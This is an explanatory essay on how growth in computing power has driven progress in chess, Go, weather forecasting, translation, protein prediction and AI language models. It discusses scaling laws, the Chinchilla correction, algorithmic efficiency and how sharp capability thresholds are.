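But these figures depend on the method, and a better method may avoid most of the computation. A chess program can skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. At best, this reduces the effective number of moves from 35 to its square root, about six, and the same thousandfold gain then adds nearly four half-moves. Accepting a good selection of items instead of the best one may also give an answer quickly. Even two extra half-moves may be enough to beat a particular opponent, so a small gain in depth may still take a program from losing to winning, as the history of computer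 chess illustrates.

Amdahl's law limits how much extra processors can speed up a program. If s is the share of the program that has to run in sequence and N processors divide the rest, the program runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times faster. With a thousand processors, it runs 91 times faster if s is 1%, but only 9.9 times faster if s is 10%. Extra processors can even slow a program down if they spend more and more of their time exchanging data.

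This cap matters much less when the job grows with the machine, as it does in weather simulation. If the sequential part stays the same size while the rest grows, a thousand processors can do about 900 times as much work as one processor in the same time, even when the sequential part takes 10% of that time. Adding processors is therefore more useful for making a simulation more detailed than for finishing it sooner.

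The sequential part may also lie outside the computer. If a research project needs nine months of laboratory experiments followed by three months of calculation, an infinitely fast computer would shorten the project by a quarter. It could save more time only by making some of the experiments unnecessary, which would be a change of method.

### Which thresholds are sharp, and who could foresee them?

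| Mechanism | How sharp is the change? | What sets the threshold? | What must one know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline or budget | Sharp for one user, gradual across many | The event, or the money available | The operations needed and the trend in speed or price |
| Crossover | The best choice switches, but errors don't jump | The two error curves | How fast each error falls, very precisely |
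| Many steps | Gradual relative to the error rate | The length of the task and the success rate people demand | The error rate per step and whether it changes |
| Feedback | Sharp when k passes one | The process itself | k, or the output at several points below one |
| Connectivity | Sharp in large networks | The pattern of links and how much has to connect | The number of links and how they form |

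People's choices matter most in tasks where many steps have to succeed. Whether an agent "can do" such a task depends on whether people require it to succeed 50%, 80% or 99% of the time, and nothing in the agent changes at any of those levels. People can't choose the point at which a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, or when a flood arrives.

A change that is sudden as k or the number of links increases may still be gradual as computing power grows. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 0.1 to the average number of links per point. Going from 0.8 to 1.2, the range in which Spencer's giant cluster appeared, would take four doublings, or eight years at one doubling every two years. Averaging can also hide sudden changes. If a thousand abilities each appear suddenly but at widely spaced levels of computing power, the total number rises smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence*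 draws this lesson from models in which learning consists of acquiring many separate skills.

A change is easiest to predict when someone knows its mechanism and can measure the right quantity beforehand, as a reactor operator does. For AI models, researchers often know neither the mechanism nor what to measure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* says that no theory can yet predict which tasks a model will master just by growing and which require its internal structure to change.

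## What did cheaper computing change in chess, weather forecasting and other fields?

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures the benefits of extra computing power by comparing computing power with results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, oil exploration and predicting the shapes of proteins. Economists usually measure what firms spend on computers, but Thompson and colleagues counted operations, because the number of operations a dollar buys has changed so much.

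For chess, the researchers measured computing power by the number of positions a program examines per second. For Go, weather and oil, they used the machine's speed in FLOP/s, and for proteins, the total amount of calculation. They measured results in chess and Go by Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, counting a draw as half a win. For weather, they used the average error in the daily high and low temperatures forecast by NOAA, the American weather agency. For proteins, they used a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted structure matches the real one, and for oil, the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded.

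They then fitted the same formula to each field: result = a + b × log₁₀(C), where C is computing power and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in it.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Growth in computing power per year | Data points for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% | 104 |
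| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 73–94% | 51% | 18–22 |
| Proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% | 5 |
| Oil (BP) | 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% | 33 |

The fitted error for three-day temperature forecasts is 5.0 °F with a computer that performs a billion operations a second and 3.0 °F with one a million times as fast. Each doubling of speed reduces the error by about a tenth of a degree, whether it adds a billion operations a second or a hundred trillion.

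Results improved steadily because computing power grew exponentially. The computing power available to chess programs grew 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. By the formula, that growth adds 34 Elo points a year, and ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019. NOAA's three-day forecast error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, also close to what the formula gives. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power, together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it, accounts for half or more of the improvement in these fields. They expect progress to slow if computing power stops getting cheaper, because each further step would cost ten times as much as the last.

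Part of this pattern comes from the way Elo ratings work. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, so the 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by about four. That is a much larger improvement than a steady number of points suggests. The temperature errors are not measured on a scale like this, and they do show diminishing returns from more computing power.

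### What the figures cannot separate

The share of variation explained measures how closely the results follow the fitted line, not how much of the improvement computing power caused. Two quantities that both rise for decades will usually fit a line well, and many other things improved alongside computing power. Forecasters, for example, gained satellites and better ways of using their measurements. The formula has no separate terms for these other improvements, so their effects are counted as effects of computing power.

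Thompson and colleagues tested for this by comparing changes between successive observations instead of levels. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was still associated with a gain of 209 points. In chess, the gain fell to 93 points, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. In weather forecasting, only the three-day forecasts still showed a statistically significant effect, of about 0.2 °F. They note that this test is demanding because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

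Their main argument that more computing power causes better results comes from experiments in the fields themselves. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, it can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two, and see whether the forecast improves. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines, which they are unlikely to have done without evidence that it helped. This is good evidence that more computing power improves results, but it doesn't show how much of the past improvement came from it.

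The oil estimate is the hardest to believe. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that would have raised its drilling success rate by 228 points. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that drilling with a fixed amount of computing power became 14 points less successful each year as companies used up the easy sites, a loss of 294 points over 21 years. Two effects this large that mostly cancel suggest that the method couldn't separate them, because computing power rose almost in step with time. When Thompson and colleagues analyzed changes instead of levels, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase halved to 22 points. They also hoped to study three other oil companies, but had too little data for two and did not trust the data for the third.

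The evidence for the growth rate of 145% a year for proteins is also weak. The estimate comes from five systems, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported how much computing power they used. Its margin of error is wide enough to include no growth.

### Chess and Go

Alan Turing wrote a chess-playing procedure around 1950 and had to carry it out by hand, since no computer could run it. Each move took him 15 to 30 minutes, and he looked only two moves ahead. A computer from 2017 could do the same work in less than five milliseconds. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program played a full game on an IBM mainframe, and in 1967 another program, MacHack, entered a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

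The chess master David Levy saw no point in playing a formal match against a program until 1977, when one called Chess 4.5 began to do well. Twenty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, using 480 special-purpose processors.

Deep Blue's victory was a change in kind by the definition used here, because no earlier machine could win such a match. But its designers had used a trend line to work out what hardware they would need, estimating that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points. Programs caught up with the best humans at a steady pace and then kept improving. By 2021 the best program, Stockfish 13, had a rating of 3547, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If the two scales were fully comparable, Carlsen at his peak would score about 2% against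 Stockfish 13.

Deep Blue relied heavily on hardware, but a better program could have played as well on a much weaker machine. Thompson and colleagues cite a test by Hippke, which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer with a 100 MHz processor. Deep Blue won three years later with far more computing power. Hippke also found that old programs play much better on modern hardware. So either better hardware or better programs could have produced a champion, and the 88% in the table greatly understates what programmers contributed.

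The measure of computing power adds to the confusion because it is based on how many chess positions a program examines per second. A more efficient program examines more positions on the same machine, so the measure overstates its computing power. A program that spends longer judging each position examines fewer, so the measure understates its computing power. Fast computers also helped programmers find better methods by letting them test each change over thousands of games between programs.

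Progress in Go depended more on new methods. After each player has made one move, a chess game can have reached 400 positions and a game of Go more than 130,000, so looking ahead becomes impractical much sooner in Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, but it took 19.

The first big advance in computer Go came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many partly random games from it and counting who wins. It doesn't need rules for what makes a position good, which nobody had been able to write well for Go. Programs using it soon played like advanced amateurs on a small board, and in 2008 one of them, MoGo, ran on supercomputers. DeepMind's AlphaGo then combined this search method with neural networks, programs that learn from examples. In 2015 it beat the European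 champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four to one.

Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo also used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. At 246 points for each factor of ten, that corresponds to about 950 points, but that rate includes the effect of better methods that came with the hardware. Neither the search method nor the learning would have worked nearly as well on the computers of 1997.

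### Weather forecasting

In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by calculation. He listed seven quantities that describe the air at any place, including its pressure, temperature, humidity and wind, and seven physical equations that govern how they change. He could not solve the equations, but Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist, found a way to solve them with arithmetic. Richardson divided the atmosphere into a grid, wrote down the values at each point, calculated how they would change over a short time, and repeated the process from the new values.

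Richardson tried to calculate the weather by hand, using data for 20 May 1910. Calculating the change over six hours for just two columns of air in central Europe took him "the best part of six weeks", as he wrote in a passage quoted in *Working draft of getting the conditions right*. His calculation was more than 150 times slower than the weather itself. He estimated that keeping pace with the weather over the whole globe would take 64,000 people, but his estimate was too low.

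Richardson's forecast was also badly wrong. He calculated that surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of its normal value, when in fact it barely changed. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, traces the error to the starting data. The measured winds and pressures did not quite balance, and in Richardson's equations even a small imbalance sets off fast waves in the air, which swamped the slow changes he wanted to predict. Lynch programmed Richardson's method on a modern computer and got the same 145-hectopascal rise. When he smoothed the starting data to remove the imbalance, the calculated change was less than one hectopascal.

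Even with a fast computer, Richardson's 1922 forecast would therefore still have been wrong. Before forecasting by calculation could work, meteorologists needed a better theory of the atmosphere, and mathematicians needed to understand when a step-by-step calculation goes wrong. Forecasters also needed regular measurements from high up, which balloon-borne instruments called radiosondes supplied by radio. All of these arrived between the 1920s and the 1940s, along with the electronic computer.

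A team led by Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann made the first computer weather forecasts in 1950, using ENIAC, an electronic computer borrowed from the US Army. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann, 1950) describes four 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to produce, so the team could only just keep up with the weather.

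The team got that far partly by reducing the amount of calculation. Each time step in a forecast must be short enough that the fastest wave doesn't cross too much of the grid in one step. With the full equations, that would have meant steps of 15 minutes or less, or nearly 100 steps for one day. Charney had found simpler equations that leave out the fast waves, which let the team take three-hour steps, or eight for the day. Lynch notes that the simpler equations also got rid of the waves that had ruined Richardson's forecast.

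ENIAC's small memory limited the grid to points 736 kilometres apart, and the team predicted only the broad flow of air several kilometres up, not rain or temperature on the ground. The forecast for 5 January 1949 was poor throughout, while the one for 31 January correctly predicted how the winds over the North Sea would turn and spread into Europe. In the calculations, 16 of the 20 low-pressure troughs that the team checked moved too slowly.

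Handling about 25,000 punched cards took up much of the 24 hours needed for each forecast. Charney and colleagues expected the next computer to make a forecast in half an hour, with a finer grid. The deadline that Richardson had missed so badly was no longer an obstacle, and according to Lynch's *The ENIAC Forecasts*, computer forecasts were in regular use within about five years. More than half a century later, Lynch and a colleague repeated the ENIAC calculation on a mobile phone in less than a second, according to *The first numerical weather prediction on ENIAC* (2011).

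More computing power did not always help. In the 1950s, researchers built models that divided the atmosphere into two or three layers instead of treating it as one. These needed more calculation and should have been more realistic, but they consistently gave worse forecasts, and American forecasters were using the single-layer model in 1958. Forecasts improved at once in 1966, when the American weather service went back to something like Richardson's full equations, with six layers, a much faster computer and a better way of preparing the starting data.

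Some later improvements were also new in kind. In 1972 the British weather service introduced a ten-layer model that included processes such as rain formation, and produced its first useful rain forecasts. In the early 1990s, forecasters began to run the same model many times from slightly different starting points. Small errors in the starting data grow until they make a forecast useless, and no computer can prevent this. But if 45 out of 50 runs predict a storm, forecasters can be far more confident than if only ten do. They can't judge this from a single run. The idea is simple, but 50 runs need about 50 times as much calculation as one.

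Between these changes, progress was steady. Lynch finds that the useful range of forecasts has grown by about one day per decade. By 2006 the computer at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was about ten billion times as fast as ENIAC, so each extra day of range came with roughly a hundredfold increase in speed. According to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022), a five-day forecast is now as good as a one-day forecast was in 1982.

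Finer grids use up much of the extra computing power. If forecasters halve the distance between points in all three dimensions, they have eight times as many points to calculate, and they usually need shorter time steps as well. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to a one-kilometre grid with 200 layers would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. Satellite measurements are also crucial to the quality of today's forecasts, according to Lynch. Forecasters could not have used those measurements fully without fast computers, so it makes little sense to give satellites and computers fixed shares of the credit.

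### Machine translation

In 1949 Warren Weaver, an American mathematician, suggested that computers could translate languages using statistics. Researchers soon dropped the idea, citing theoretical reasons, and most later systems used handwritten dictionaries and grammatical rules. In 1988 a team at IBM finally published a working statistical model.

The IBM program learned from sentences that people had already translated. It estimated how likely each French word was to correspond to each English word from how often they appeared in matching sentences. From English text alone, it also estimated which words tend to follow one another. To translate a French sentence, it searched for an English sentence that was likely both as a match for the French words and as English. It needed no grammar rules from people, but the estimates are poor without a very large number of sentences. The team used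 2.87 million sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages.

According to the IBM researchers, the main problem had always been "the relative impotence of the available computers and the dearth of machine-readable text", not the theoretical objections. They wrote that computers had become about 100,000 times faster since 1950 and could hold hundreds of millions of bytes. The price of a gigabyte of storage also fell, from more than $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars.

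The price of storage was probably not decisive for IBM. If a sentence takes up 100 bytes on average, 2.87 million sentences fill about 0.3 gigabytes, which would have cost around $29,000 in 1981. IBM could easily have paid that, though many university departments could not. The shortage of text may have mattered more. Weaver could not have bought millions of translated sentences in machine-readable form at any price, because hardly anyone kept text on computers in 1949. By the 1980s many publishers and governments did, because computers had become cheap.

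The method also required more than Weaver's idea and a faster machine. The IBM team had worked on speech recognition, and it brought techniques for estimating hidden quantities, such as which word in a sentence translates which word in the original. Mathematicians had developed those techniques in the 1960s and 1970s. Still, it took almost forty years for computers to become fast enough, and for enough text to become available, to make the central idea practical. It then began to replace an approach that had improved more slowly, a crossover that most researchers of the 1950s could not have foreseen. Neural networks have since replaced the statistical method.

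### When a new method mattered more

Faster computers alone could never have predicted a protein's shape by trying every possibility. A protein is a chain of small units that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. A medium-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. Checking them all on a computer a trillion times faster would still take as long as checking 10²⁸⁸ shapes on the original one.

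Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 6.7 points, but their five systems differ in method as well as in computing power, so the gain reflects both. For example, the five include DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which learned from proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured.

A second test in the same paper kept the method fixed. The team behind Rosetta@home, a project that uses tens of thousands of computers around the world, ran its program with increasing amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase raised the score by 0.3 points for the hardest proteins and by 0.6 to 0.8 points for easier ones. (Thompson and colleagues describe the gains as 3%, 6% and 8%, but the coefficients in their table are a tenth of that.) The five systems in the main comparison differ in computing power by a factor of about 100,000.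 By the first estimate, that difference would add 33 points to the score. With Rosetta's method on the hardest proteins, it would add 1.5 points, or 15 if the larger percentages are right. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from better methods, although AlphaFold's method also needed a great deal of computing power to train.

Weather forecasting has recently changed in a similar way. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF (2025) began regularly producing sets of 51 forecasts with an AI system that learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to develop, instead of solving equations at every step. ECMWF found that the system beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% on some, including temperature near the ground. It also produces a forecast about ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The formula fitted by Thompson and colleagues implies that better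 forecasts need more computing power, but these needed less.

ECMWF still needs its older, physics-based system and runs it alongside the AI one. The AI system works on a coarser grid, and it learned largely from a record of past weather that ECMWF reconstructed with its physics-based model, so decades of conventional computing went into it. ECMWF upgraded both systems in 2026. The AI system began forecasting waves and snow cover, and the physics-based system got better at combining measurements of air, ocean and sea ice.

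### How often does progress jump?

Chess ratings and weather forecasts improved steadily, but five fields are too few to show whether steady improvement is normal. AI Impacts, a research group, studied a wider range of technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group wanted to know how often a technology suddenly moves far ahead of its earlier trend, to help judge whether AI might do the same.

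AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention counts as a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke with it, a test that requires judgement.

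AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps, each equal to ten or more years of progress, in 20 of them. Of these jumps, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. They released so much more energy for their weight than earlier explosives that AI Impacts counts them as about 7,000 years of progress. A ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum superconducting temperature.

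These numbers don't show how common jumps are in technology as a whole, because AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them. Its researchers started from about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora, and then chose trends for which they could find data. AI Impacts calls the result a "loose upper bound" on how frequent jumps are. It also warns that the data probably contain many small errors, and that it may have missed jumps in trends it followed for only a short time.

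The number of jumps also depends on how one draws the earlier trend. British warships made 17 jumps in size between 1637 and 1876 compared with linear or exponential growth, but none compared with a curve that gets steeper over time. A jump in one measure also may not be a jump in what people care about. Of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, 11 had large jumps. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had one. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly provide more explosive energy for the same amount of money than earlier explosives.

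Only two of the cases are about what computer programs can do, and neither contains a jump equal to ten years of progress. One is AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current wave of AI, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. The other is chess. From 1984 to 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's victory, the best programs went from losing to world champions to beating them easily, yet their ratings rose without such a jump.

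## How do AI models improve with more computing power?

AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, was a neural network, a type of program that was already more than twenty years old. A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. From the late 1980s, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained similar networks to read handwritten digits, and banks used them to read cheques. For most other tasks, researchers preferred methods in which people decided what a program should look for, such as particular patterns of edges in a photograph.

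AlexNet was far larger than its predecessors. LeNet-5, which LeCun's group published in 1998, had about 60,000 parameters and learned from 60,000 small grey images of digits. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million colour photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained it in five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. They entered it in the ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at each photograph's category, out of a thousand. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

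Krizhevsky and his colleagues thought they could improve these results just by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Neural networks had needed faster hardware to overtake the older methods, but they had also needed changes in design and labelled data. AlexNet's units were simpler than LeNet's, which made training several times faster, and its designers switched off some units at random during training so that the network would not just memorise its examples. The arrangement of the layers mattered too, because removing any one of five particular layers made the results worse, even though each held no more than 1% of the parameters. And the network could not have learned without the photographs, which people had collected from the web and labelled by hand.

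### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI research keeps going through crossovers like this one. Available computing power changes little over the few years a research project lasts, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the subject. Over a decade or two, computing power grows so much that more general methods overtake the program. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computing power: search, which examines many possibilities, and learning. Programs with a lot of built-in human knowledge gain less from faster machines because that knowledge makes them complicated.

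Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" include chess, Go and speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, the American military's research agency, sponsored a contest between speech recognition programs. Some relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that assumed less and calculated far more, and these won. Neural networks later recognised speech much better, with even less built-in knowledge and more calculation.

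Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks. AlexNet illustrates this. The five layers mentioned above are convolutional, so each applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can therefore detect it everywhere. People designed this property in, so the network did not have to learn it. Sutton accepts that image networks keep convolution and a few similar assumptions. The disagreement is therefore about how much knowledge to build in, and neither essay gives a rule for deciding.

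The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems the lesson applies to. In the cases Sutton cites, a program can easily get huge numbers of examples, and its answers are easy to check. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won. A program that designs drugs cannot test them on millions of patients, and a faster computer doesn't remove that limit. Some general methods also don't benefit from more computing power. Trying every possible shape of a protein is a completely general method, but no computer will ever finish it. The lesson is a useful warning against methods that cannot use more computing power, but it doesn't identify in advance which of the other methods will succeed.

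### Scaling laws

Sutton argued from history, without a formula. A year later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how much language models improve with more computing power.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.30, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Researchers average this over many tokens. A scaling law then relates the average loss, L, to the training compute, C:

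L = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. For example, a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" can end in many ways. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how fast it falls as compute grows.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, over seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, made little difference to the loss within a broad range.

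With an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Suppose E is 1.7 and the reducible loss starts at 1.0.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 2.20 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same proportion of the remaining reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much compute. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a laboratory can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger before paying to train it.

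The result depends heavily on E, which nobody can measure directly. Kaplan and colleagues left E out of their formula, so their exponent describes the whole loss, though they noted that the loss must eventually level off. If E is 1.7 and the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the whole loss drops by 5%, but the part above E drops by a third. A formula that includes E therefore needs a larger exponent to fit the same measurements.

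### The correction of 2022

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute must trade model size against the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with twice as many parameters can learn from only half as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text.

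Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the work at DeepMind with more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

They then tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much text. The losses in this table come from their formula. The last row is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

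| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training operations | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60% | 67.5% |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. For about two years, laboratories that followed the earlier advice had used much of their compute to train larger models, when training on more text would have improved the models more.

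Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier study had set the pace of training badly. Laboratories normally make large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan's team planned its runs for one fixed amount of text and used the loss partway through to stand in for shorter runs, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedule. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the difference between the two studies to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out those that represent individual tokens, which are a large share of the total in small models.

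If a laboratory always chooses the best balance, the two exponents in the 2022 formula combine into one for compute: 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30% rather than 11%, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute rather than a million times. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of the published charts and got a value for E of 1.82 instead of 1.69. Total loss falls predictably within the range researchers have tested, but it is uncertain how much of it remains to be removed.

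### Why the loss doesn't show what a model can do

The formula puts Chinchilla's loss less than 3% below Gopher's, but Chinchilla answered an extra 7.5% of the exam questions correctly. No one could have predicted the size of that gain from the formula.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a long multiplication, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 99% where the old one gave it 1%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, so the average falls by 0.0000046. In the worked example above, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 24,000 times as much. The model has learned to multiply reliably, but the loss curve looks the same. The loss can also fall without any new skill, because a model gets slightly better at predicting commas and common phrases.

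Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out, borrowing Anderson's phrase "more is different." They compared the loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly for decades even though one can't tell from the growth rate which technologies are responsible. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether individual skills arrive suddenly while the loss changes smoothly.

### How much of the growth came from better chips?

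According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000 times. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown only 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

Because these rates multiply together, their logarithms show how much each contributes. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70 and that of 1.49 is 0.17, so better value from chips accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth. Spending on more chips, or on using them for longer, accounts for the rest. The figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2, which is close to 5.

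The estimate that chips account for a quarter of the growth in training compute is rough, because the chip figure covers 2023 to 2025, while training compute has been growing at the stated rate since 2020. The share also depends on which years of chip data are used. At the 6% a year that buyers saw until mid-2024, chips would account for about 4% of the growth, and at the later rate of a doubling each year, 43%. If the share had been a quarter for the whole period since 2020, chips would have supplied about a factor of ten out of the 10,000, and spending about a factor of a thousand.

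The trillionfold fall in the cost of computing made large AI training runs affordable, but most of the recent growth in training compute has come from larger budgets. If budgets stopped growing, better chips would take about four years to deliver the increase that now takes one year.

### What better algorithms add

Researchers also find ways to get the same result from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a wide margin of error, from 1.8 to 5.3 times. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the gain from new training techniques and better data at about three times a year.

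At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, then the best open model of its kind. It was trained with about a tenth of the compute used for the next best, Meta's Llama 3. V3 contains many small sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token. It saves memory by keeping a compressed record of the text it has already processed, and during training it learns to predict more than one token ahead.

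If algorithms and data improve threefold a year while training compute grows fivefold, the combined effect is like increasing compute 15-fold each year.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Logarithm | Approximate share of the combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better value from chips | 1.49 | 0.17 | 15% |
| More spending | 3.4 | 0.53 | 45% |
| Better algorithms and data | 3 | 0.48 | 40% |

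This kind of accounting assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested that assumption and found that it fails. The paper starts from an estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed the main innovations of that period from small models, one at a time, they could account for a factor of less than ten. Other innovations they looked up in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

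The researchers found most of the missing gain by comparing different types of network at several scales. Until 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers, which replaced them, let every token draw directly on the earlier ones and process a whole passage at once during training. The two types have different scaling exponents, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolating this to the largest models, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change to transformers. For small models, algorithms have improved far more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

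The finding also undermines the shares in the table above. Suppose a new design's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The advantage is then 64 times as large for a laboratory with a million times as much compute, and that increase can't be credited to the design or the compute alone because it depends on both. Sutton would expect this pattern, since he argues that the methods that gain most from extra compute win in the end. But the evidence is an extrapolation from small experiments, because nobody has trained an LSTM with as much compute as a modern transformer.

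*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher estimate because it measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls. One version of the calculation, which leaves out some doubtful models, gives an average 44-fold fall per year. But the results for different levels of ability range from about 17-fold to more than 3,000-fold per year, which is too wide a spread to support a single rate. Developers who are catching up can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, an advantage the leaders did not have.

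Users care more about the price of a result. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. That fall reflects better algorithms, cheaper chips and competition among the companies that sell access to models, so it is not comparable with the threefold gain in training.

### Spending compute on the answer

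Scaling laws of this type cover only training compute. A trained model also uses compute each time it answers, about two operations per parameter for every token it produces. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a 200-token answer takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the same question takes about a hundred times as many.

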